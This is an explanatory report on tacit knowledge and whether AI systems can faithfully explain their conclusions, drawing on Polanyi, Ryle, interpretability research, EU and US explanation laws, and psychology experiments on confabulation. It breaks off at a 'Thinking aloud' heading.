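# Tacit knowledge and the limits of explanation: can AI systems be required to explain their conclusions so that humans keep pace?

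## What is tacit knowledge, and what counts as an explanation?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person or system can use but cannot fully put into words. Explicit knowledge, its counterpart, is stated in words, rules or formulas that another person can use. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi brought the term "tacit knowledge" into use in the 1950s, and for decades the debate about it centred on craftsmen, laboratory scientists and company managers. The concept now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because some people want AI systems to explain their conclusions, so that humans can check the conclusions, absorb the knowledge behind them and keep pace. An explanation here is a statement offered to a person about why a conclusion holds or how a system reached it, so the proposal can only work for knowledge that someone or something can state.

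### Knowing more than one can tell

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was recognising a familiar face. People can pick a friend out of a crowd of thousands, but hardly anyone can say how. Polanyi thought this was true even when a witness conveys a face using the police Identikit, a set of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines for assembling a likeness. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026), a paper on tacit knowledge and computer memory, recounts his argument that the kit works only because the witness can match each drawing against the remembered whole, without being able to say how.

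Medicine depends on the same sort of recognition. A dermatologist might look at a dark spot on a patient's back and judge it to be a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. She can name some warning signs, such as a lopsided shape, a ragged edge and uneven colour, but plenty of harmless moles have ragged edges. She reaches her judgement because the spot looks wrong to her, not by adding up signs.

Two decades before Polanyi's book, Ryle's *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945) distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. Suppose a strong chess player teaches a weak opponent every rule, maxim and trick she can think of. He memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly, because he does not notice when a maxim applies, or notices but cannot work out what to do with it. A further maxim about when to use the others would not help, because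 he would have to apply that one too, and so on without end. A medical student who has memorised the list of warning signs is in the same position when examining an actual mole.

Ryle thought it always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. He gave the example of logicians, who extracted their formulas from arguments that people were making competently before Aristotle. But he denied that knowing the formula amounts to having the skill.

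Later philosophers have argued over whether knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, thinks much of this argument misreads Ryle. She writes that he used the two phrases in a technical sense, while in ordinary talk they often amount to the same thing. In her example, a puppy that knows how to sit on command also knows that it should sit. Whatever we call the knowledge involved, Ryle's chess player still shows that reciting a rule and applying it well are different achievements.

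### Three reasons why knowledge stays untold

In a 2010 book, the sociologist Harry Collins, who spent decades among physicists, classified tacit knowledge by what stops people from telling it to others.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but have not stated, because nobody saw that it mattered or nobody was in a position to pass it on. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe an early type of gas laser. Scientists who built one from the circuit diagram naturally stood its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser failed. Those who had spent time with a group that owned a working device tended to copy the group's habit of mounting the capacitor upside down, just above the top electrode. This kept the connecting lead short and its inductance (its resistance to sudden changes of current) low, so the laser might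 work. The builders did not need to understand inductance to copy the arrangement. Physicists later wrote down the reason for it, so relational knowledge can become explicit, but new relational knowledge keeps arising as a science moves on, so some always remains unstated.

Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body and brain, like knowing how to ride a bicycle. Collins holds that science could in principle spell out this knowledge too, and that people can't ride by the formula only because they compute too slowly. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, disagrees. When a master butcher carves an ox, the best wrist angle depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force used a moment before. Cheng argues that no set of if-then rules can capture variables that all depend on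 one another. That may be true of if-then rules, but physicists routinely describe such variables with differential equations, which are also explicit knowledge. Collins seems to be right, though a full account of the dermatologist's visual system would not teach a student to see what she sees.

Collective tacit knowledge is held in a group's practices and changes with them. The usual example is knowing how to speak a language acceptably. For the dermatologist, it would include a sense of how much doubt her colleagues tolerate before they cut and which new findings the profession currently takes seriously. Collins sees no way, even in principle, to make this kind of knowledge explicit.

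### What a neural network stores

Early AI programs mostly handled tasks for which people already had explicit rules. In an essay in Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati describes how the field then moved to tasks that people perform tacitly, such as recognising faces and voices, once there were enough labelled examples to train neural networks.

A network for judging moles takes in a photograph as a long list of numbers, one or more for each point of the image. Its basic unit multiplies each incoming number $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results with a constant $b$, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function $f$:

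$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b).$$

The output $y$ feeds into further layers of units, and the last unit produces a score for "melanoma". The weights start out random, so the scores are worthless at first. During training, a program compares the score for each photograph with the correct label, calculates the small change to each weight that would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this for a great many photographs. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns by the same procedure, but its task is to predict the next word of a text.

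Nobody ever writes a rule about ragged edges, and the finished file doesn't contain one. It contains numbers, called weights. Each judgement draws on a great many weights, which usually contribute to many other judgements too. An engineer can therefore print out every number and follow every multiplication without learning which features of the photograph the score depends on.

### Do language models have tacit knowledge?

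Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that large language models can have tacit knowledge in a sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. Davies placed tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A program that stores the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" and looks it up to answer a question has explicit knowledge. A system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule, whatever goes on inside it. This is a weak condition, since a network that sorts photographs of cats and dogs may conform equally well to "pointy ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat". A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule is not stated anywhere inside it but describes an internal structure that causes its behaviour.

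He set three conditions. The inputs and outputs must mean something. Inputs that share a meaning must pass through a common mechanism to the output. Those inputs must also share some property inside the network that routes them to that mechanism. For example, several differently worded prompts about where the Eiffel Tower stands might all lead to "Paris". A network that has memorised each prompt separately gives the same answers as a network with a single mechanism for the fact. An experimenter can tell them apart by changing parts of each network, because a change to the common mechanism alters all the answers, while a change to one memorised link alters only one.

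Davies himself thought that neural networks fail the condition about a common property. The word "coffee" produces one pattern of activations (the numbers a network computes while it processes an input) in "drinking coffee" and a somewhat different one in "a cup of coffee", so no single pattern can do the routing. Budding replies by weakening the condition. Language models turn words into lists of numbers in which similar meanings lie close together, and she thinks closeness is enough. The condition existed only to guarantee common processing, for which there is some direct evidence, so weakening it is less suspect than loosening a test to let a candidate pass usually is. In 2022, Meng and colleagues altered the weights of an early language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The model also gave the new location when the questions were paraphrased, and its answers about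 unrelated facts mostly stayed the same.

Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to generalise, and some affected other facts. Another team found in 2023 that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, which casts doubt on the method for locating a fact.

Her conclusion also concerns something narrower than Polanyi's example of the face. A language model can state that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but an observer cannot directly read how its weights store that fact. Budding distinguishes knowledge that is tacit because finding it takes hard interpretative work from knowledge that is tacit because the structures responsible cannot be described in words even in principle. Better tools could reveal the first kind. Cheng argues that everything valuable in a language model is of the second kind, because a complete set of readable rules would amount to an expert system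 (a program built from specialists' stated rules), and expert systems were weaker than language models. But the weakness of the rule sets that people managed to write does not show that every possible rule set is weak.

Collins and Thorne deny that language models acquire collective tacit knowledge. Their main evidence is a survey in which Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard detector design. All of them dismissed the paper, although one praised its text, equations and figures. They had never heard of the journal or the author, its citations stayed within a small group, and it read like a crank attack on relativity. Physicists learn this judgement as apprentices, largely by talking in small closed groups, whereas language models train on what people write.

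Collins and Thorne concede that a model might reach similar verdicts statistically from the written record, and that models able to learn from speech could pick up more. They doubt this would be enough without something like a physicist's structured apprenticeship. They also report a test from April 2025, based on a well-known puzzle in which a game-show contestant does best to switch boxes if she wants the car and not a goat. In their version, the game takes place after an apocalypse. All 20 language models advised switching, while all ten people whose answers they kept mentioned that a survivor might prefer the goat. The test is small, the models are now old, and the result has more to do with common sense than with talk among experts. Their broader claim, that models fail as soon as a question is new, is now harder to defend. Chuma and colleagues relate that in July 2026 someone using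 the AI model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. Collins and Thorne do make an exception for fields with settled rules, which may include mathematics but mostly excludes medicine.

Budding's view and that of Collins and Thorne could both be right. A network might respond to a pattern in skin that no dermatologist has named, yet its training data might include nothing about the corridor conversation in which a department decided to stop removing a certain kind of borderline mole.

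### Why it is true, and how the system got there

Suppose a network labels the dermatologist's photograph "melanoma" and outputs an explanation with the label: the spot is lopsided, its edge is ragged, and its colour is uneven. The explanation can be read as evidence from the skin that the label is correct, or as a description of how the network reached the label. A pathologist can use a biopsy to test whether the label is correct, but the biopsy can't show how the network reached it.

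An explanation can give true reasons for a conclusion without describing how the system reached it. Kambhampati cites a study in *JAMA Dermatology* in which surgeons' ink markings on the skin beside benign moles easily misled a commercially approved system for detecting melanoma. If ink raised the score in the dermatologist's case, the explanation could describe the spot accurately and still be wrong about how the system produced the score.

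A faithful explanation correctly describes what produced the output. A plausible explanation is one that a reader finds convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Budding describes an image classifier that recognised horses very well. Researchers who examined it found that it was relying on a watermark, which appeared on all the horse pictures in its training data. The test pictures came from the same collection, so its scores could not expose the Problem. "It has a mane and four long legs" would have been a plausible explanation of the classifier's output, but not a faithful one. "The score depends on a patch of purple ink" is faithful, but a reader could mistake it for a malfunction. Only experiments can settle whether a language model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers, is faithful.

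In mathematics, too, the justification for a conclusion can be separate from the process that produced it. A correct proof establishes its theorem for anyone who can check it, though it may omit the hunches and false starts that led there. In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a trained network proposes steps and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, accepts or rejects them. Chuma and colleagues observe that Lean checks only the end product, while whatever guided the search stays in the network's weights. This does no harm to a reader who wants to know whether the theorem is true. But a doctor using an AI system seldom has anything like a proof of its diagnosis. If she cannot check the diagnosis itself, she has to rely on the system's account of how it reached that diagnosis, so she needs the account to be faithful.

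### Persuasion, verification, understanding and new ability

An explanation can also affect its reader in different ways. It may only persuade the dermatologist, who reads the paragraph, finds it sensible and books the operation. A plausible explanation can persuade her to do this even if the spot is harmless.

Verification means establishing that a conclusion is correct, with or without grasping why. The biopsy does this for the melanoma, and would do so even if the network had given no reasons. The Jacobian counterexample is a purer case, since anyone with the training can confirm it in a brief calculation. The mathematician Terence Tao said that, presented that way, it looked like a "massive miracle", and he then wrote what he called a "digestion" of it. He wanted understanding, which means grasping why something is true and being able to use that reasoning in new cases. A dermatologist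 who understood the diagnosis could say which change in the spot would have made it harmless, and could apply the same reasoning to a spot of another colour on another patient.

More explanation does not always produce understanding. Ryle describes a pupil who understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but cannot see that the conclusion follows. His teacher adds the statement that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this and recites it with the rest, but still does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher can keep adding statements, each about the one before, and the pupil can accept them all, but none gives him the ability to draw the inference.

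Knowledge transfer is a lasting improvement, gained from using a system, in what a person can do without it. To test for this in a dermatologist, someone has to take the system away and give her new cases some weeks later. Asking her whether the explanation was helpful is not enough. Transfer can also happen without understanding. A trainee who studies several thousand photographs with the system's labels might learn to spot melanomas she used to miss, but be no better able to say how she does it.

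## Why should AI systems explain their conclusions, and what must they explain by law?

Researchers have proposed that AI systems explain their conclusions so that people can control the systems and learn from them. Legislators have required explanations for a narrower purpose, to let people object when a computer turns them down for a loan or a job.

### Criticism that comes too late

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), argued against the belief that nothing comes out of a machine unless people have put it in. His evidence came from programs that played checkers (draughts). Such a program rated each possible move by adding up features, such as pieces gained and freedom to move, each multiplied by a weight. From time to time it reviewed its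 past games and looked for weights that better matched the wins and losses. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer, who had chosen the features but could not foresee the weights or the resulting play.

Wiener granted that people can perhaps understand any machine they build "sooner or later". But he worried that, because a machine works faster than its operators think, they may understand what it was doing only long after it has finished, when criticism no longer helps. He wrote that, to prevent disasters, human understanding of machines should develop "pari passu" (at an equal pace) with what the machines can do.

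One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory that runs automatically for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt because unsaleable bottles pile up before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. His off switch works, but he does not know when to press it. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because he cannot feel where his limbs are.

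This is a good argument for timely information, but it doesn't show that the information has to be an explanation. A weekly count of unsold bottles would have saved the factory owner, and he could have read it without knowing how the machinery planned its output. Wiener advised people who cannot interrupt a machine to be quite sure beforehand that they have given it the right purpose. He did not ask for machines to explain anything.

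### A machine that has to teach

Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, wanted machines to explain themselves. In a 1988 paper on the future of machine learning, he proposed three criteria for a program that learns. A program meets the weak criterion if it uses examples to do better on new cases. It meets the strong criterion if it also states what it has learned in explicit symbols. It meets the "ultra-strong" criterion if people can also understand what it states and perform better as a result.

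A program that learns to diagnose moles meets the weak criterion if it labels new photographs more accurately after training. To meet the strong criterion, it must also print a rule such as "if the border is ragged and the spot has grown within six months, suspect melanoma". To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must also make a trainee who studies the printout better at diagnosing moles herself. Stephen Muggleton and colleagues, who later ran experiments on the ultra-strong criterion, made it stricter by requiring that people do better than they would have done by studying the same examples without the machine's help.

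Michie's criterion requires knowledge transfer, which an experimenter can test by counting the trainee's mistakes on new moles.

However, he worked largely with programs that learn explicit rules. Such a program prints the rule it applies, so anyone who learns the printed rule has learned what the program found. A neural network has no such rule to print. If a language model writes a sentence about ragged borders next to its diagnosis, the trainee might well improve by reading it, even if the diagnosis depended on something else. In that case, she would have learned what was already in the dermatology textbooks, and whatever made the model better than the textbooks would still be in its weights.

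### A tutor with a picture of its pupil

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, updated the idea for language models. Interpretability is research into how AI models work, and most of it involves examining a model's internals. The five researchers, all at Google DeepMind, propose also using the model's ability to hold a conversation. In "agentic interpretability", a model takes the initiative in helping a person understand it. Over several turns, it works out what the person knows and where she is confused, and chooses its explanations accordingly. She also comes to understand the model better.

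Their reason is close to Wiener's. They fear that without a breakthrough in interpretability, people, especially lay people, will fall further and further behind the systems they use.

They illustrate the idea with an imaginary chess tutor, an extension of an earlier study in which grandmasters learned concepts from the program AlphaZero. The tutor discovers that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It picks a concept that no human has named, sets her puzzles slightly harder than she could solve alone, and answers her questions as she goes. To find out whether she has learned the concept, an experimenter shows her a new position $x$. She predicts whether the concept applies, which gives $\hat{c}$, and the experimenter compares this with the model's own verdict:

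$$c = f(x).$$

If nobody can obtain the model's verdict directly, the experimenter can check whether her chess rating goes up.

An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A player might understand the model well enough to predict its verdicts reliably and still play no better chess, like Ryle's pupil who could recite every maxim. Kim and colleagues hope explanations will pass both tests, but Michie would have counted only the second.

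They also admit that models do not know why they behave as they do. They compare models to native speakers, who speak fluently but struggle to teach anyone the rules. A tutor does not have to state everything it teaches, though. It can choose examples, set quizzes and correct mistakes, and the pupil may pick up something that neither of them can put into words. Where knowledge is tacit, conversation therefore looks more promising than a written explanation.

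Kim and colleagues support their argument with hypothetical examples rather than an experiment. They acknowledge that an experiment would be hard to run because each pupil's answers change what the tutor does next, so no two pupils receive the same lesson. They suggest using language models in place of pupils during development, which would be quick and cheap but would not show whether people learn. They accept that the final tests need humans and that the method may not suit deceptive models.

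### What the proposal assumes

For explanations to help humans keep pace with AI systems, five things have to be true:

1. The system, or someone examining it, can put the grounds for its conclusion into words.
2. The words describe the real grounds.
3. Readers can tell good grounds from bad ones.
4. Readers absorb the grounds well enough to use them later on their own.
5. All this happens fast enough to matter.

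Each of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. A network might respond to a pattern for which nobody has a word, or its explanation might cite a ragged border when ink raised the score. A doctor might approve any explanation that reads well, or judge every explanation correctly and remember none of them a month later. A hospital's system could also assess ten thousand photographs overnight while its dermatologists have time to study only forty explanations a day. The first four assumptions might then hold for those forty, but the rest would go unstudied.

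Wiener accepted that people can eventually find the grounds for a machine's conclusions, and his argument depended entirely on how quickly they can do so. Michie measured success by whether people absorbed the explanations. He could assume that the explanations matched the programs' reasoning, because his programs applied the rules they printed. Kim and colleagues also need explanations that match the system's reasoning, but their tutor is a language model, so this assumption could be false.

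Some uses of AI don't need all five. Someone who wants to object to a decision needs to know the real grounds for it and be able to spot a bad one, but she doesn't need to learn anything lasting from the explanation. Lawmakers have mostly had this use in mind.

### The European right to an explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

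Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to information. Anyone subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" from the "controller", the organisation that decides how and why to process their data. Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, and recitals are not binding by themselves.

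The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score showing that her credit standing was very good.

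A court in Vienna appointed an expert after receiving an explanation that contradicted the decision. He wanted the agency to hand over the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different people would get the same value. He also wanted a list of the scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check that all this was true.

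The CJEU instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise, easy to find and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. In a press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court said that it could be appropriate to tell people the extent to which different data would have changed the result.

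The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this argument must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would reveal a business secret.

The words "actually applied" require what this report calls a faithful explanation, and the rest of the test requires one that an ordinary person can follow. A company can meet both requirements for a simple scoring rule. For a large network, an accurate explanation may be too hard to follow, and simplifying it may make it inaccurate. Someone in CK's position may also have to trust an official to check the part she cannot see.

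### One refused loan

Suppose Anna applies online for an €8,000 loan. The lender's computer adds up points for four factors and refuses anyone with fewer than 600. Anna gets 570. The table shows her points and what would have happened if one entry in her file had been different. The figures are invented, and real scorecards usually have more factors.

| Factor | Anna's file | Points | Changed entry | Points after the change | New total |
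|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,400 | 180 | €3,000 | 200 | 590 (refused) |
| Time at address | 11 months | 60 | 3 years | 110 | 620 (accepted) |
| Recent credit applications | 2 | 70 | None | 110 | 610 (accepted) |
| Missed payments | 1 | 260 | None | 330 | 640 (accepted) |

Article 22 applies because no human took part and the refusal affects her significantly. If the lender had bought the score from an agency and relied heavily on it, the agency would have had duties too. The CJEU ruled in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing such a score can itself count as an automated decision.

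Anna asks for the logic involved, and the lender normally has a month to reply. It would probably be enough for the lender to list the four factors, describe how each affected her total, and tell her that three years at her address would have got her the loan. If the lender said only that her score was too low, she would learn nothing about how it used her data. Sending her only the formula would not be enough either.

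Anna reads this and sees the mistake at once, because she has lived in her flat for eleven years, not eleven months. She contests the decision, a member of staff corrects the file, and she gets her loan. The explanation has done everything the court wanted, but Anna still doesn't know whether people who stay at one address are more likely to repay their debts, or why they would be.

Now suppose the lender replaces the scorecard with a neural network, which has no points to list. An engineer can still change "11 months" to "3 years" in Anna's file and run the network again to get a new score. The lender can then truthfully tell her that a longer stay would have changed the result, although nobody can say how the network combines its inputs. This method avoids the problem of tacit knowledge by describing what the system does without putting what it has learned into words.

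With hundreds of inputs, many different changes would have turned Anna's refusal into an acceptance, and the lender chooses which ones to mention. Each statement it makes also holds only for Anna's file. For a neighbour with a different income, three years at the same address might make no difference. The court also requires an account of the procedure and principles, so a national court could decide that a few statements of this kind are not enough.

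### Article 86 and the 2026 Omnibus

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 gives people a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system in one of the areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, law enforcement and credit assessment. Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure, which is also on the list. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

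The duty falls on the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, so Anna would ask her lender for an explanation, not the company that built its software. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also applies where a human makes the final decision, so it could cover Anna if a loan officer had looked at her score and then turned her down. It applies only as far as other EU law does not already give her the same right. The Act does not define "main elements", but explaining the system's role and the decision's main elements could take much less detail than explaining how the system calculated a score.

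In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus. The amendment postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems in the Annex III areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were running late and companies were finding it harder than expected to comply. The affected uses include credit assessment, according to the National Law Review.

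The Omnibus does not appear to have postponed Article 86. The amended *Article 113*, which sets the dates, delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for these systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which is not among the exceptions, so it applies from the general date, 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, also reports in *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) that the Omnibus did not change the general date.

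Whether Anna could use the right today is less clear. Article 6, which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III. A lender could argue that until December 2027 no credit-scoring system is legally "high-risk", so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. Anna's lawyer could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists. Even if she won, the lender might have little to tell her, because the rule requiring software makers to give deployers the information needed to interpret a system's output is also postponed. The Act as adopted in 2024 also exempted most high-risk systems already on the market until someone significantly changed their design. For now, the GDPR is a much safer route for Anna.

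### What American lenders have to tell applicants

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses a complete application must give the applicant an adverse-action notice within 30 days of receiving the application. The notice must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days. It is not enough for the lender to say that she failed to reach the required score or to cite internal policy.

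The official commentary on Regulation B suggests how to find the reasons in a credit score. For each factor $i$, the lender can take the average points $a_i$ of the applicants who only just passed and subtract the points $x_i$ of the applicant it refused:

$$d_i = a_i - x_i.$$

The factors with the largest shortfalls $d_i$ are the principal reasons. The commentary also allows a comparison with the average of all applicants, and advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

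Suppose that the applicants who barely passed on Anna's scorecard averaged 175 points for income, 95 for time at address, 80 for recent applications and 255 for missed payments. Her shortfalls are then −5, 35, 10 and −5. An American notice would give time at address as the main reason and recent applications as the second. It would leave out her missed payment because applicants who barely passed did no better on that factor, on average. Yet the table shows that a clean payment record would have raised her total more than any other change. Both explanations accurately reflect the same scorecard, so a company's choice of method can determine which factor it gives as the main reason.

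The commentary requires lenders to disclose their actual reasons, even when an applicant may not see how those reasons relate to repaying a loan. Lenders do not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so they can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying more.

If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also applies. The lender must name the agency that supplied the report, disclose any credit score it used and the key factors that lowered that score, and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors.

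The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms are too complex to understand. It added that lenders who use approximate methods to explain a model after the fact must be able to confirm that the approximations are accurate, which may be impossible for some models. In 2023 it warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on its sample form if the real reason was something else.

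The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone citing either circular should first check its current status. The duty to give reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, so withdrawing a circular does not remove it. The official commentary also carries more weight than a circular, because the statute protects lenders who follow the commentary in good faith.

### Contesting a decision and learning from it

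The GDPR, at least, requires explanations largely to help people contest decisions, rather than to pass on knowledge. The CJEU said the "main purpose" of the information right is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. It reasoned that nobody can do this effectively without first understanding the reasons for the decision. For this purpose, a person needs to understand only as much as the objection requires.

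The American rule is a partial exception. When Congress extended the duty to give reasons in 1976, a Senate committee described it in a report as a protection against discrimination, but also expected it to educate consumers. Rejected applicants would learn where their credit standing fell short and could improve it. A notice that lists "recent credit applications" might teach Anna to make fewer of them. But she would be learning how to get approved, and the lender does not even have to tell her whether a factor was too high or too low. Michie would have wanted her, or better still the loan officer, to become better at judging who will repay.

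Article 4 of the AI Act, on AI literacy, comes closer to requiring that people learn something. It originally required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI systems understood them sufficiently. The European Union softened this in the Omnibus, and companies now only have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Even the original version was about understanding AI systems, so a bank could have complied fully without its staff learning anything its credit model had discovered about borrowers.

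The laws also do not cover many of the conclusions people would most like to learn from. Article 86 covers the uses in Annex III, but an AI system that diagnoses melanomas normally counts as a medical device, which comes under a different annex. Article 22 of the GDPR does not help the patient either if a dermatologist makes the final decision. No one has a legal right to an explanation of a mathematical proof, because a proof is not a decision about a person.

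The laws also do little about Wiener's worry, because enforcing them can take years. In CK's case, which concerned a phone contract costing €10 a month, an Austrian court first ruled for her in October 2019, and the CJEU gave its answer in February 2025. The case then had to go back to Vienna for a judge to work out what the agency still had to tell her.

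## How well can human experts explain what they know?

Psychologists have found that people are much better at producing reasons for their judgements than at identifying what caused them. A dermatologist who wants to remove a mole, for example, can give her patient a reason, and he will normally take it as a true account of how she decided, but it may not be. People who want AI systems to explain themselves often have this kind of exchange in mind.

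### Reasons a stranger could have given

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident, both here and in a survey of 378 people about nightgowns, while trying unsuccessfully to influence choices with smells.

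In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name things such as a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the average frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide for the detergent, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

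An older experiment shows how easily people credit the wrong cause. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. If someone was stuck, he casually set one cord moving as he wandered past. Typically within 45 seconds, the person tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it. Slightly less than a third mentioned Maier's hint under persistent questioning. He had first shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them said that it had helped and that the real hint had not.

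Nisbett and Wilson proposed that someone who is asked what caused her judgement reports what would plausibly cause such a judgement, rather than looking back at how she reached it. If so, a stranger should be able to guess the causes as well as she can.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a job application. Women read a long file on a candidate for a counselling post, in which the experimenters varied five details: her looks, her academic record, a car accident, coffee she spilled over the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader gave the candidate four ratings and estimated how each detail had affected them. The experimenters calculated the true effects by comparing the ratings of readers who got different versions. Outsiders who had not seen the file guessed the effects from a one-line description of each detail. The table shows how well the answers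 agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Rating | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers correctly reported what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but outsiders guessed just as accurately (0.98), since everyone knows that a good academic record suggests intelligence. On the other ratings, readers did no better than outsiders, and both did badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

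These correlations are less exact than they look, because each rests on only five points, one for each detail, and on averages that could hide individual readers who knew what had swayed them. Critics who reanalysed the data found clear evidence that people had some access to their own reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A student who gave his mother's detergent as his reason may have been naming a real cause, though not the only one. People probably know some of their reasons, but a sincere and sensible answer is weak evidence that they have found the right one.

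### Defending a choice they never made

Averages over groups cannot show that any particular person's reasons are false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to get around this problem in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed participants the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it.

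Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when those they mentioned in interviews afterwards are included. They noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Some participants justified their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. This is confabulation, a sincere-sounding but false account of one's reasons. Others praised the smile of a woman who was not smiling, evidently still describing the face they had picked.

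Raters who did not know which photographs had been switched scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty. They found no difference between reasons for real choices and reasons for choices the participants had never made. The reasons for the real choices may have been true, but a listener could not have told this from how they sounded.

The Psychologist, a British magazine, reports Johansson as saying that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the switch but were too polite to mention it. Participants might also not have cared much about strangers' faces, but *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010) used jam and tea, which people buy for themselves. After people chose between two samples, the experimenters secretly switched the contents of the containers, then asked them to taste or smell their choice again and explain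 why they preferred it. People noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. According to The Psychologist, a lack of motivation did not seem to explain this either. None of these people were making expert judgements, though, and experts such as dermatologists would presumably notice if a case they had just judged were switched for another.

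### Thinking aloud

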